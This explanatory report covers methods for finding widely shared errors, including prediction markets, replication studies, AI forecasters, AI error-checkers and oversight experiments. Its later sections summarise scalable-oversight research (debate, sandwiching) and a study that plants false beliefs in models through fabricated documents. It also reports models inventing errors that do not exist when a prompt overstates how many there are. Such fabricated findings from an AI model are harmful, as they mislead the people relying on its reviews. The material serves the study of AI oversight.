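Most dissenters are probably wrong. A large majority usually has more evidence behind it, and in computer simulations by Prelec and colleagues, majorities of 90% were right about 90% of the time. Famous dissenters who were right are unrepresentative, because people forget most of those who were wrong. An expert may also dissent out of rivalry or attachment to an old theory.

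Even so, someone has to be the first to reject a shared error before others discover it, so ignoring dissenters would mean ignoring the first people to notice a mistake. Evaluators can consult dissenters without believing most of them, because a false flag wastes only the time it takes to check.

Two disputes about the cause of a disease show why it helps to look for consequences that others can check. In the early 1980s, Warren and his colleague Barry Marshall argued that bacteria cause ulcers. From 1987, the molecular biologist Peter Duesberg argued that HIV does not cause AIDS. All three were qualified scientists who opposed a strong consensus, so their credentials could not have settled either question. Treatment results provided better evidence. Antibiotics that killed the bacteria stopped most ulcers from returning, which supported Marshall and Warren. Drugs that suppress HIV kept AIDS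 patients alive, which counted heavily against Duesberg.

A second expert's objection is strong additional evidence if the expert reached it independently. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 textbook claims are false, and that a specialist rejects half of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. The specialist flags 10 false claims and 49 true ones, a precision of 17%. If a second specialist is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, both will reject about 5 false claims and 2 or 3 true ones. Precision rises to 67% for these shared rejections, though recall falls from 50% to 25%. If the second specialist is a former student of the first, their mistakes will overlap and the gain will be much smaller. Evaluators with limited time can start with the claims that specialists from rival schools both reject, then check objections raised by only one specialist that come with evidence.

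## Settling disputed claims with events and prediction markets

Most methods described so far need somebody to judge whether a flagged claim is false, and that judge may hold the same false belief. A forecast avoids this problem if people write the question before its answer exists. Someone who predicts that a bridge will stay open all winter is right if it stays open, whatever the engineers believed in autumn. The resolution is the later event, measurement or ruling that settles the question.

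In *Could gambling save science?* (1995), the economist Robin Hanson argued that academic institutions tend to reward researchers for being popular rather than right, and he proposed that scientists bet on their controversies. A researcher with an unpopular view could then profit if it turned out to be correct. Funders could also put money behind a question without choosing who should study it or how. According to *Gambling can save science* (2015), Hanson's paper inspired the economist Anna Dreber and her colleagues, and in 2012 the psychologist Brian Nosek agreed to their request to add betting to his large project of repeating published experiments.

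### From a belief to a question

Most beliefs are too vague to bet on. The table shows how doctors in 1985 could have turned the accepted explanation of ulcers into a question with a definite answer.

| Part of the question | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Stress and excess acid cause most stomach ulcers. |
| Observable consequence | In a randomised trial, ulcers return within a year at least as often in patients who take antibiotics and an acid-reducing drug as in patients who take only the acid-reducing drug. |
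| Date | 31 December 1990 |
| Source | The published counts from the first such trial with at least 100 patients |
| Rule for unclear cases | If no such trial has reported by the date, or more than a fifth of its patients dropped out, the organisers return all bets. |

The two sides have to disagree about whether the consequence will occur. The prediction "Acid-reducing drugs will help patients" could not have settled the dispute, because supporters of the bacterial theory also expected those drugs to relieve symptoms.

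The choice of source can reintroduce the shared error. If the organisers had used the leading textbook of 1990, they would have paid people for predicting what its authors believed. Counts of returning ulcers depend much less on anyone's theory.

The rule for unclear cases matters because traders will look for loopholes once money is at stake. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that gaming of resolution criteria is a constant problem with prediction markets.

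### Prices and scores

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who thinks the event is 70% likely expects to gain 15 cents on a contract that costs 55 cents, so they buy, and the price rises. People who think the event is less than 55% likely sell, and the price falls. The price at which trading settles is only a rough collective probability, because it also depends on how much money each side has and how much risk each will take. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, consider interpreting the price as a probability reasonably robust when traders start with equal sums and make fairly small bets.

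A small market may have nobody to trade with at a given moment, so Dreber and colleagues used a program that always offers to buy and sell. If s is the number of contracts it has sold on balance, its price is

P = e^(s/b) / (e^(s/b) + 1),

where a larger b makes the price move less with each trade. Each trader had $100. At the chosen setting, a $10 bet moved the price from 50% to about 55%, and a $100 bet moved it to 82%.

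This gives a lone dissenter more influence than a poll or an average would. Suppose a textbook claim trades at 95%. A dissenter who bets $100 against it pushes the price down to about 35%, and receives about $357 if the claim fails. Other traders can push the price back up, but only by risking their own money.

The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

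If an event has a true chance q and the forecaster gives it probability p, the average score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The second term is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. The first term depends only on the question, so Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* points out that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than 0.207 on questions whose true chance lies between 30% and 70%.

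### Fifty accepted claims

Suppose evaluators choose 50 claims that they and a model both accept, give each a 90% chance of holding up, and write a question for each. They expect 45 to hold up, but only 35 do. If the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation is √(50 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 2.1, so 35 is about 4.7 standard deviations below 45. If every claim had a 90% chance, a result this bad would occur about once in 13,500 tries. The evaluators' average Brier score is 0.25, the same as if they had answered 50% every time.

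Unless the tests were faulty, some of the shared beliefs are false. If the 50 tested claims were a random sample of 1,000 accepted claims, the best estimate is that about 285 of the other 950 would also fail, but the calculation does not identify which ones. If the evaluators had picked the claims that were easiest to test, even that estimate would be unreliable.

Independence also matters, because claims that rest on the same faulty instrument tend to fail together. With a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes, the standard deviation rises to about 5.2 and the shortfall is only 1.9 standard deviations.

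### Betting on replications

The best evidence on markets in science comes from replications, in which researchers repeat a published study on new participants. Dreber and colleagues ran markets on whether 44 findings from three leading psychology journals would replicate. The traders were psychologists, 47 in the first round and 45 in the second. They could read the original study and the plan for its replication, but could not bet on a replication they were working on. Trading lasted two weeks.

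Of the 41 replications that were complete by publication, 16 succeeded. If a price above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right on 29 of the 41. The traders had given estimates in a survey beforehand, and the average estimate was right on 23 of 40. When Dreber and colleagues gave more weight to people who said they knew the topic well, the survey average was right on only 20.

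Camerer and colleagues (2018) tested 21 findings from experiments published in *Science* and *Nature* between 2010 and 2015. Because published effects are often exaggerated, they made the replications large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect half the original size. Thirteen findings replicated. The effects in the replications were about 50% smaller than in the original studies, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate*. The prediction markets and the survey each correctly predicted whether the finding would replicate in 18 of the 21 cases.

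Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled these two projects with two others.

| Findings | Number | Replicated | Markets right | Surveys right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, published 2008 | 40 | 15 | 28 | 23 |
| Experimental economics, 2011–2014 | 18 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Psychology, 1977–2014 | 24 | 11 | 18 | 16 |
| Social science in *Science* and *Nature*, 2010–2015 | 21 | 13 | 18 | 18 |
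| All | 103 | 50 | 75 | 68 |

The markets beat the surveys in two projects and tied in the other two. Overall, the markets were right 73% of the time and the surveys 66%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The markets' forecasts were clearly closer to the outcomes on average (a distance of 0.384 against 0.423), because their prices were further from 50%. But most of that advantage disappeared when Gordon and colleagues treated each person's survey answer as a yes-or-no vote and used the share of yes votes as the forecast, which reduced the surveys' average distance to 0.39. Evaluators who cannot afford a market would lose little accuracy by running a survey instead.

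To search for errors using market prices, we can treat every price below 50% as a flag. The markets flagged 31 findings, of which 28 failed to replicate, a precision of 90%. But 53 findings failed in total, so recall was only 53%. The surveys flagged 22 findings, of which 20 failed, so their precision was almost the same but their recall was 38%.

The market and the survey both predicted success for 24 or 25 of the findings that failed to replicate, which is nearly half of them. The survey would have exposed at most one of the failures that the market missed, which is unsurprising because the same people took part in both. The average market price was 63%, but only 49% of the findings replicated, so these researchers were collectively too confident in their own literature.

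A much simpler rule, based only on p-values, predicted replication as accurately as the markets. The p-value of a result is the chance of seeing data at least as extreme if there were no real effect, and journals usually accept results with a p-value below 0.05. Among the 103 findings, 74% of those with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Someone who predicted replication only for findings at or below 0.005 would therefore have been right on 75 findings, the same number as the markets. The market prices correlated more strongly with the outcomes than this rule did (0.58 against 0.46), so they carried some extra information. Still, an evaluator who wants to know which findings in an answer key are doubtful should probably start with the p-values.

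### Later results and the SCORE programme

More recent markets have done about as well or slightly worse. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, examined forecasts for classic findings in social psychology and decision making. They found that replication outcomes had a correlation of 0.43 with market prices and 0.26 with survey forecasts. They called the evidence only suggestive and concluded that running a replication is far more informative than predicting one.

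The largest test was SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. It began in 2019 and sampled claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Its researchers tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 of those papers. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of the claims (55%) replicated. The rate was 49% when counted by paper.

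Two teams forecast the replicability of 3,000 papers, one using prediction markets and paid surveys and the other using structured group discussion. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares their forecasts with the results of 37 replications. The markets team was right 73% of the time and the discussion team 68%. This is a difference of about two papers, which gives little reason to prefer either method on accuracy.

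### Can AI systems predict replications?

Three teams in SCORE built automated systems to assess replicability, including a market in which all the traders were programs. According to *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*, the systems agreed modestly with human judgements but could not distinguish claims that replicate from claims that do not. The teams had designed them to predict experts' opinions of each claim, so they could also learn the experts' mistakes, as probes trained on human labels can.

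Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, had language models play the participants in 14 behavioural studies and checked whether the simulated answers showed the published effect. The best model, Mistral 7B, reached an F1 score of 77%. Nine of the 14 studies had replicated, so if the score treats replicable studies as the target, answering "replicates" every time would score slightly higher, at 78%.

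A public competition has since tested newer systems on claims whose outcomes the organisers withheld. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* compares each team's best system with a score of 0.25, which a system would get by always answering 50%.

| Round | Claims scored | Teams better than 0.25 | Replication rate, highest-rated fifth | Replication rate, lowest-rated fifth |
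|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points above the lowest-rated fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

The systems in the last two rounds clearly distinguished stronger claims from weaker ones. Their main problem in the third round was overconfidence. That round used health research, and 46% of the claims replicated, compared with 52% and 55% in the earlier rounds. The teams had seen the earlier outcomes and may have expected a similar rate. With only 41 claims, some of the decline could also be chance. A system that ranks claims well is useful for deciding what to test first, even if its probabilities are too high.

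### AI forecasters and skilled people

AI systems do better on ordinary forecasting questions, such as those about elections, prices and conflicts. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Half come from prediction sites and half from regularly updated databases. The institute compares the systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions.

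In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On the questions from prediction sites, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, compares AI systems with ten professional forecasters on the same new questions. In mid-2025 the professionals were ahead of a team of the ten best systems by 20 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that by summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from zero. A team of all 274 systems was 12 points behind, so adding weaker systems made the forecast worse. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports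 that in August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament.

These comparisons have several known faults:

- **Leaked answers.** Some studies ask a model about events that have already happened. The model may have read about the outcome in training, or a search engine may return a page written afterwards. *AI forecasting in 2026* distrusts claims of parity from such tests for this reason. ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid the problem by asking about the future.
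- **An old human baseline.** ForecastBench's superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems have kept improving since then while the human score has stayed frozen. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the institute lists the same caveat and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.
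- **Visible prices.** ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each question that comes from a prediction site.
- **Lopsided questions.** Half of those questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so most traders already regard them as nearly settled.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what a forecaster would score on ForecastBench by copying the market price. On the benchmark's 100-point scale, where always answering 50% scores 50, copying the price scores about 71. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than copying the price would. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for multiple tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

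For finding shared errors, forecasting more accurately than the market price matters more than matching the superforecasters. If most traders hold a false belief, the price reflects it, and a system that stays near the price will repeat their mistake. A system that departs from the price and is right more often than chance has found something the traders missed.

### When no event is coming

Many false beliefs do not predict anything that will happen soon. For example, no event may ever expose a wrong date in a local history. Evaluators can often create such an event by arranging for someone to check the evidence. In the earlier example, two Wikipedia articles disagreed about the age of the architect Lúcio Costa. In a prediction market, traders who have not seen his birth record could bet on the year it gives, and a researcher would obtain the record after trading closes. This takes money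 and a surviving document, and it does not help with questions that no single record could settle, such as why an empire fell.

The source used to resolve a market may also contain the error. The replications in the pooled data copied the original methods as closely as possible. If a questionnaire measures the wrong thing, the replication will probably give the same misleading result, and the traders who bet on success will win. A successful replication shows that a result recurs, but the published explanation may still be wrong. In a blog post about the first replication markets, Gelman (2015) objected to describing the hypotheses as "true" or "false" and thought that a "probability of being true" generally has no real meaning here. Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by asking about a measurement and using a different method from the one that produced the original claim.

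A failed replication can be wrong too. Suppose a replication has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect and a 2.5% chance of finding one by luck when there is none. If the market price is 55%, the probability x that the effect is real satisfies

0.9x + 0.025(1 − x) = 0.55,

which gives x = 60%. If the replication then fails, x falls to 13%. Dreber and colleagues made this kind of calculation for their own findings. After a failed replication, the median probability that the hypothesis was true was 6%, but for one finding it was still 80%. They suggested running further replications of the findings that had failed despite a high price.

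Small markets may do little more than repeat the consensus. In the pooled data, prices and survey averages correlated at about 0.84, and the markets made 65% of their eventual improvement in the first hour. Paying an automated market maker to offer trades makes it worthwhile for a dissenter to trade. But if no trader has evidence against a false belief, a larger subsidy will not change the price.

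Events can take months or years to settle a claim. Traders in the first replication markets waited about five months for their money, and SCORE took about seven years from its start to its main results. Long delays also distort prices. At an interest rate of 4%, a certain payment of $1 in ten years is worth only 68 cents today, so nobody would pay 90 cents for it. Organisers can fix this by paying interest on the stakes. A market can be useful long before its question resolves. In the pooled data, 90% of the reduction in error came within the first week, so evaluators could start checking the low-priced claims then.

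### Self-resolving markets

A self-resolving market pays traders without any outside event. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen proposed a design in 2023 that works as follows:

1. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts, and report their own probability.
2. After each report, a random draw decides whether the market closes.
3. The last forecast takes the place of the outcome. The organisers pay the earlier traders according to how much each moved the probability towards it.
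4. The last few traders get a fixed fee, because there is nobody after them to score them against.

If a trader changes the forecast from r to p and the final forecast is f, the trader earns

f ln(p / r) + (1 − f) ln((1 − p) / (1 − r)).

Suppose the forecast probability that stress and acid cause most ulcers is 90%, and a doctor with evidence about bacteria lowers it to 40%. If the evidence persuades later traders and the final forecast is also 40%, the doctor earns 0.75. If they ignore the evidence and the forecast returns to 90%, the doctor loses 0.55.

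The rationale for the design is that the last trader has seen every earlier forecast and so should know more than anyone before. The design assumes that traders interpret one another's forecasts correctly and that the last one reports honestly for a fixed fee. Under its assumptions, honest reporting is an equilibrium, as in peer prediction. The market can reveal evidence that a few people hold privately, but like peer prediction, it will not expose a false belief that all the traders share.

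### Randomly chosen audits

Evaluators can also open markets on many claims and test only a few. Dreber and colleagues, who credit the idea to Hanson, suggest closing the market first and then randomly choosing which studies to replicate. For example, evaluators could open markets on 1,000 items from an answer key, draw 50 at random for testing after trading closes, and refund all bets on the rest. Traders do not know which items will be tested, so they have a reason to price all 1,000 carefully.

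The refunds weaken that reason. If reading a paper would earn a trader $20 in a market that is sure to resolve, it earns only $1 on average when one claim in 20 is tested. The organisers can multiply the payments by 20, but then who wins most of the money depends on which few claims happen to be tested. AI forecasters could help because they can price thousands of claims cheaply. They would have to forecast what a test would find if somebody ran it, and Alexander lists such conditional forecasts among the things AI systems have yet to prove they can do well.

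Random audits still depend on sound tests and a draw that nobody can influence, but they do not require any trader to know the truth. If everyone shares a false belief and the draw selects it, the test can expose the error and the traders lose money. Because the draw is random, the results also show how far to trust the prices of claims that were not drawn.

Dreber and colleagues also suggest using prices to decide which studies to replicate first, for instance those the market rates least likely to replicate. This finds errors quickly, but in the pooled data, testing only studies priced below 50% would have missed 25 of the 53 that failed to replicate. As with other rankings of doubtful answers, evaluators should therefore also test a random sample of the rest.

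## Confirming suspected errors and estimating how many remain

A search can work well and still return mostly false alarms, because false claims are rare in most collections worth searching. Suppose evaluators run a checker on 10,000 claims, of which 200 are false. The checker catches 160 of the false claims, a recall of 80%, but also flags 5% of the 9,800 true claims, which adds 490 false alarms. Only 160 of its 650 flags are correct, a precision of about 25%.

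The collection contains 49 true claims for every false one. The checker flags 80% of false claims and 5% of true ones, so it flags 49 true claims for every 16 false ones, and only about 25% of its flags are correct. In a collection where 42% of the items are faulty, as in FrontierMath, 92% of the same checker's flags would be correct. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a checker's precision in one collection will hold in another.

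Better recall hardly raises precision. A checker that caught all 200 false claims would still have a precision of 29%. If it caught 160 but wrongly flagged just 1% of the true claims, its precision would be 62%.

The search also provides some information about the claims it did not flag. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among answers that nobody reviews:

π(1 − R) / (1 − b),

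where π is the share of all answers that are wrong, R is recall and b is the share sent for review. Here that is 0.02 × 0.2 / 0.935, or about 0.43%, which matches the 40 missed errors among 9,350 unflagged claims. The claims that pass are more reliable than the collection as a whole, but only someone who knows π and R can calculate by how much.

If a specialist needs an hour to check each flag, confirming each real error takes about four hours. Models can now produce flags much faster than people can check them. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has long paid readers who find mistakes in his books. Newsroom America (2026) reports that by late November 2026 he had temporarily stopped accepting reports because readers using language models were sending them faster than he could check them.

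### 872 supposed errors in astrophysics

In November 2026, Casey Handmer announced that an audit with Claude Opus 5.5 had indexed about 150,000 astrophysics papers, checked 50,000 and found nearly 1,000 major errors. The published list had 872. Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, pointed out that most of the 50,000 papers got only a shallow screen for things like plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, which found very little. The 872 errors came from a deeper check of 659 papers, the 200 most cited and 459 added later, for an average of about 1.3 "major errors" per paper.

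Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, looked at a few of the flags on papers he knew. The first on the list was for a 2015 paper about how the chemical make-up of galaxies changes over time, which reported that its simulations matched observations. According to the audit, the match relied on mixing different ways of calibrating the measurements. Torrey thought that "match" was perhaps generous but that the evidence supported it, so he did not count it as an error. He also said the audit's correction relied on a single calibration, which specialists avoid because each one is known to be uncertain. According to Durrett, Torrey had co-written a paper critical of the original claim, which makes his defence of it more persuasive.

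There is also a reasonable case for the audit. Mistakes in heavily cited papers matter more than most, and specialists could reply to individual flags because the list was public. Durrett calls the goal of fixing the literature with AI "great". Other searches of this kind have been fairly precise. Bianchi and colleagues confirmed 83% of the flags they checked in AI papers, and all five of Castillo-Ramirez's flags in mathematics were real errors. But five out of five is weak evidence, because a checker with 55% precision would get all five right about one time in 20.

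Torrey's sample is just as small. If he had drawn two flags at random and found both to be false, the list's precision could still plausibly be as high as 78%. But his sample wasn't random. He chose papers he knew, and critics are more likely to publish replies to bad flags than to good ones. His replies show that the list contains false alarms, including its first entry, but they aren't enough to estimate how many of the 872 flags are real. Specialists could estimate this by judging 100 flags drawn at random, and their result would probably be within about 10 percentage points of the true precision.

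### Ways to settle a flag

Adjudication means deciding whether a flagged claim is false. The table ranks six methods by how little their verdicts depend on what people already believe.

| Method | What the verdict still depends on | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The axioms, the proof checker and a person's reading of the formal statement | The formal statement differs from the claim that people believe |
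| Computation | The program and its inputs | Someone copies a wrong constant from a reference table |
| New measurement | The instrument and the theory behind it | A replication reuses a misleading questionnaire |
| Blind re-derivation | What one specialist has learned | The specialist and the question's author learned from the same textbook |
| Expert panel | What the field believes | Twelve doctors in 1975 agree that stress and acid cause ulcers |
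| Debate between models | The judge's beliefs and the text the models trained on | Both debaters cite the same mistaken papers |

Evaluators can use the highest method in the table that suits the claim. A proof checker can't confirm the date of a battle, for instance. Flags on the same list may need different methods. The fourth flag on the astrophysics list is that a method for simulating exploding stars does not conserve momentum exactly, contrary to the claim in its paper. Anyone with the code can test this by running it and comparing the total momentum before and after. The first flag needs a panel, because no calculation can decide whether the simulations in question agree with observations well enough to count as a match.

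Mistakes by the adjudicators matter more when most flags are false. Suppose an adjudicator judges 90% of claims correctly, whether the claims are true or false. Of the 650 flags above, the adjudicator will confirm 144 of the 160 real errors and 49 of the 490 false alarms. About a quarter of the "confirmed" errors are then false, and an evaluator who changes the answer key to match will add 49 new mistakes to it. A second, independent verdict on the 193 confirmed flags would remove most of these false confirmations. Letting adjudicators answer "undecided" also helps, because they don't have to guess when the evidence is weak.

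Debate is last because the arguments and the verdict may both come from the same mistaken text. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do, and hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without one.

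The judges in that experiment had a tool that confirmed which quotations came from the story, and every question could be answered from the story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also gave judges questions with no hidden text, where the judge's only disadvantage was being a weaker model than the debaters. On those questions, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

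Shared errors are even harder to settle by debate, because the literature supports the wrong side. In 1975, a model assigned to argue that bacteria cause ulcers would have lost to one citing hundreds of papers on acid. But it might have found evidence that nobody else was looking for. Debate is therefore more useful for gathering evidence than for reaching a verdict, and evaluators can use one of the stronger methods to test what the losing side found.

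### AI critics as assistants to human reviewers

A critic is a model that points out problems in a piece of work, usually so that a person can check them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes an early example, OpenAI's CriticGPT, which was trained to find bugs that people had inserted into code written by ChatGPT. On code with natural mistakes, people preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than they did. It also found hundreds of errors in training data that human raters had marked as flawless, which is close to what a search for shared errors needs to do.

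CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Teams of one person and one critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The person in such a team mainly filters out false alarms, which works only if they can tell them from real errors.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and from three AI models. The scientists rated a criticism's significance only if they judged it correct, and its evidence only if they also judged it at least slightly significant. On a measure that combined correctness, significance and evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each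 paper.

That comparison somewhat favours the models, because they could raise at most five points per paper, while human reviewers raised almost nine on average. Reviewers who raise more points will include more trivial ones. The more useful result for finding errors is that 26% of the issues in the AI reviews were ones no human reviewer had raised.

The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, mostly because they did not know a subfield's conventions, lost track of material in long papers and their supplements, or treated minor issues as serious. Torrey's objection to the first astrophysics flag, that specialists avoid relying on one calibration, seems to show that the model did not know a convention. A reviewer from outside the subfield would probably not know it either, so evaluators should send such flags to someone who works on exactly that subject.

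The wording of the request can also produce false alarms. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages with three to seven language errors each. Some prompts overstated the number of errors by two, and others understated it by two. This difference of four shifted the GPT and Claude models' reported counts by 3.3 to 3.7 errors on average, but barely affected those of two Gemini models. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one real error when the prompt gave no number. When told there were six, it reported the same error and added five false ones, four of which were spaces that were not in the text.

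A prompt that mentioned errors without giving a number had a much smaller effect. It changed each model's average count by less than one error per passage, and the count fell slightly for two of the six models. All the passages contained errors, so the experiment does not show what happens when someone tells a model to find errors in a text that has none.

### Testing a search with planted errors

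Before trusting a search, evaluators can insert mistakes into correct material and see how many the search finds. This measures recall directly because the evaluators know which mistakes they planted.

In an early experiment, Liu and Shah put one technical error into each of 13 computer science papers, and language models found seven of the errors, according to *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025). *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) automated the procedure. The researchers took papers accepted by a large machine learning conference in 2025, had GPT-5 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite passages so that a central claim no longer held, and filtered out trivial edits. This produced 713 papers, each with a known error. The model being tested then ranked the passages most likely to contain a serious mistake.

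GPT-5 did best. Its top three passages included the planted error 19% of the time, and its top ten included it 39% of the time. Someone who read all ten passages for every paper would have come across a planted error in about one passage out of 26. Some of the other 25 might have contained real mistakes that the original reviewers had missed. To reduce this common problem, Xi and colleagues chose papers that had passed peer review.

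The same problem affects tests that use natural errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced a 2025 benchmark of 91 errors in 83 papers, taken from withdrawn papers and an online forum where readers criticise published work. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Any flag outside the list of 91 was counted as false, but Bianchi and colleagues estimated that AI papers contain about four real mistakes each, so some of those flags may have been correct.

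Checkers have improved a lot since then. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested models on economics papers that evaluate public policies. When each paper had one known error, the first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors, the best models of February 2026 found five in six, and OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in July. The lowest price of a checker that finds half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. But models found a smaller share of the errors when a paper contained more than one, as natural papers often do, and their stated confidence was too unreliable to use for deciding which papers a person could skip.

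Evaluators can also use the planted errors to estimate how many natural ones there are. Bianchi and colleagues' checker found 60% of the errors they planted. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, their figure of 3.9 real errors per paper rises to 3.9 / 0.6, or 6.5.

That assumption is doubtful in general and very unlikely for shared errors. A planted error usually contradicts the rest of the document. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives two examples. In one, the researchers changed "a 2.25× speed-up" to "a 2.5× speed-up" near the start of a paper and left 2.25 in the results. In the other, they reversed a statement about the data while a later section still described it correctly. A checker can find both errors by comparing two passages, without knowing anything about the subject. An author's misconception creates no such contradiction, because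 the author will have written the rest of the paper to fit it.

Evaluators could imitate a shared error more closely by planting a false belief in a model instead of in a document. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues trained models on many fabricated documents that all supported a false claim. The models often came to treat the claim much like real knowledge, though claims that contradicted basic facts about the world were easier to dislodge. A tester could plant 50 such beliefs and count how many a search finds. The test would still be too easy for any search that can look things up, because all other sources support the truth.

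### Sandwiching

Planted errors test whether a method finds mistakes the tester already knows about. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra suggested a different test, which she called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts use the model and the method under test to answer questions they could not answer alone. The experts take no part until the end, when they mark the answers. If the non-experts' answers match the experts', the method has helped people supervise a model more capable than they are.

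Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants discussed multiple-choice questions with an unreliable AI assistant. They did better than both the assistant alone and people without it, but still made mistakes when the assistant was persuasively wrong.

To test a method for finding errors, non-experts could use it to decide which of 200 claims from a specialist field are false. Comparing their verdicts with experts' verdicts would show how well the method works for people who cannot judge the claims unaided. The test is realistic because evaluators of a very capable model will often be unable to judge its claims unaided.

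The experts' beliefs limit what the test can show, because non-experts lose a point when they correctly reject a claim that the experts wrongly accept. One of the two tests that Bowman and colleagues used was MMLU, which has errors in roughly 6% of its questions, so some of the "expert" answers were wrong. Evaluators can ask the experts to explain each disagreement before they see who gave which answer. This may expose a slip, but it probably won't expose a misconception that all the experts share.

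### Models that stop at a date

Evaluators can test whether a model finds errors by using the many past errors that historians and scientists have already corrected. They train the model only on text from before a certain date, ask it to find false beliefs of that time, and compare its list with what people have learned since. In this test, the graders know about errors that the experts of that time did not recognize.

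Suppose we give a model trained on text up to 1975 a list of 200 medical claims that doctors accepted at the time, and later research has overturned 20 of them. If the model flags 40 claims as errors and 10 of those are among the 20, its recall is 50% and its precision appears to be 25%. Its true precision may be higher, because some of the other 30 claims may be errors that no one has discovered yet.

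Suitable models exist, though they are small. A group led from the University of Zurich trained the Ranke-4B models, which have four billion parameters each, on text that stops at one of several dates between 1913 and 1946. Far less text exists from before 1946 than from today, so these models reason much worse than current ones. If a test fails to find the errors of 1913, the cause may therefore be the weak model rather than the method. Testers could instead give stronger models the beliefs of a recent year, but few of that year's false beliefs will have been overturned yet.

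Text from after the cut-off can easily get into the training data. A book from 1890 may have an introduction from 1990, and a scanned journal may carry the wrong year. The testers also know which claims were later found to be wrong. If they ask a model trained on text up to 1975 "Could bacteria cause ulcers?", they have already done the hardest part of the work by choosing the question. A fair test has to draw its claims from textbooks of the period, whether or not those claims were later found to be wrong.

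The ulcer case also shows how misleading the written record can be. In 1954, a study of tissue from more than 1,000 patients reported no sign of the bacteria that earlier researchers had described. From 1958, the Greek doctor John Lykoudis treated ulcer patients with antibiotics, but he could not get his results into a major journal. A model that read everything in print by 1975 would have found good evidence against a bacterial cause, the correct explanation, and little for it. Even with perfect reasoning, it could at best have listed the question as worth an experiment.

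Errors that people have overturned are also a biased sample, since they are the ones somebody managed to find, often because a new instrument or treatment made the mistake obvious. A method that does well on them may do much worse on errors that remain uncorrected.

### Capture–recapture

Even a method that has passed these tests will miss some errors. Two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many. Suppose the first finds a errors, the second finds b, and m of these are the same. Let N be the unknown total. If the second reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the first one did, then the second should find the same share of the first reviewer's errors as of all errors:

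m / a = b / N, so N = ab / m.

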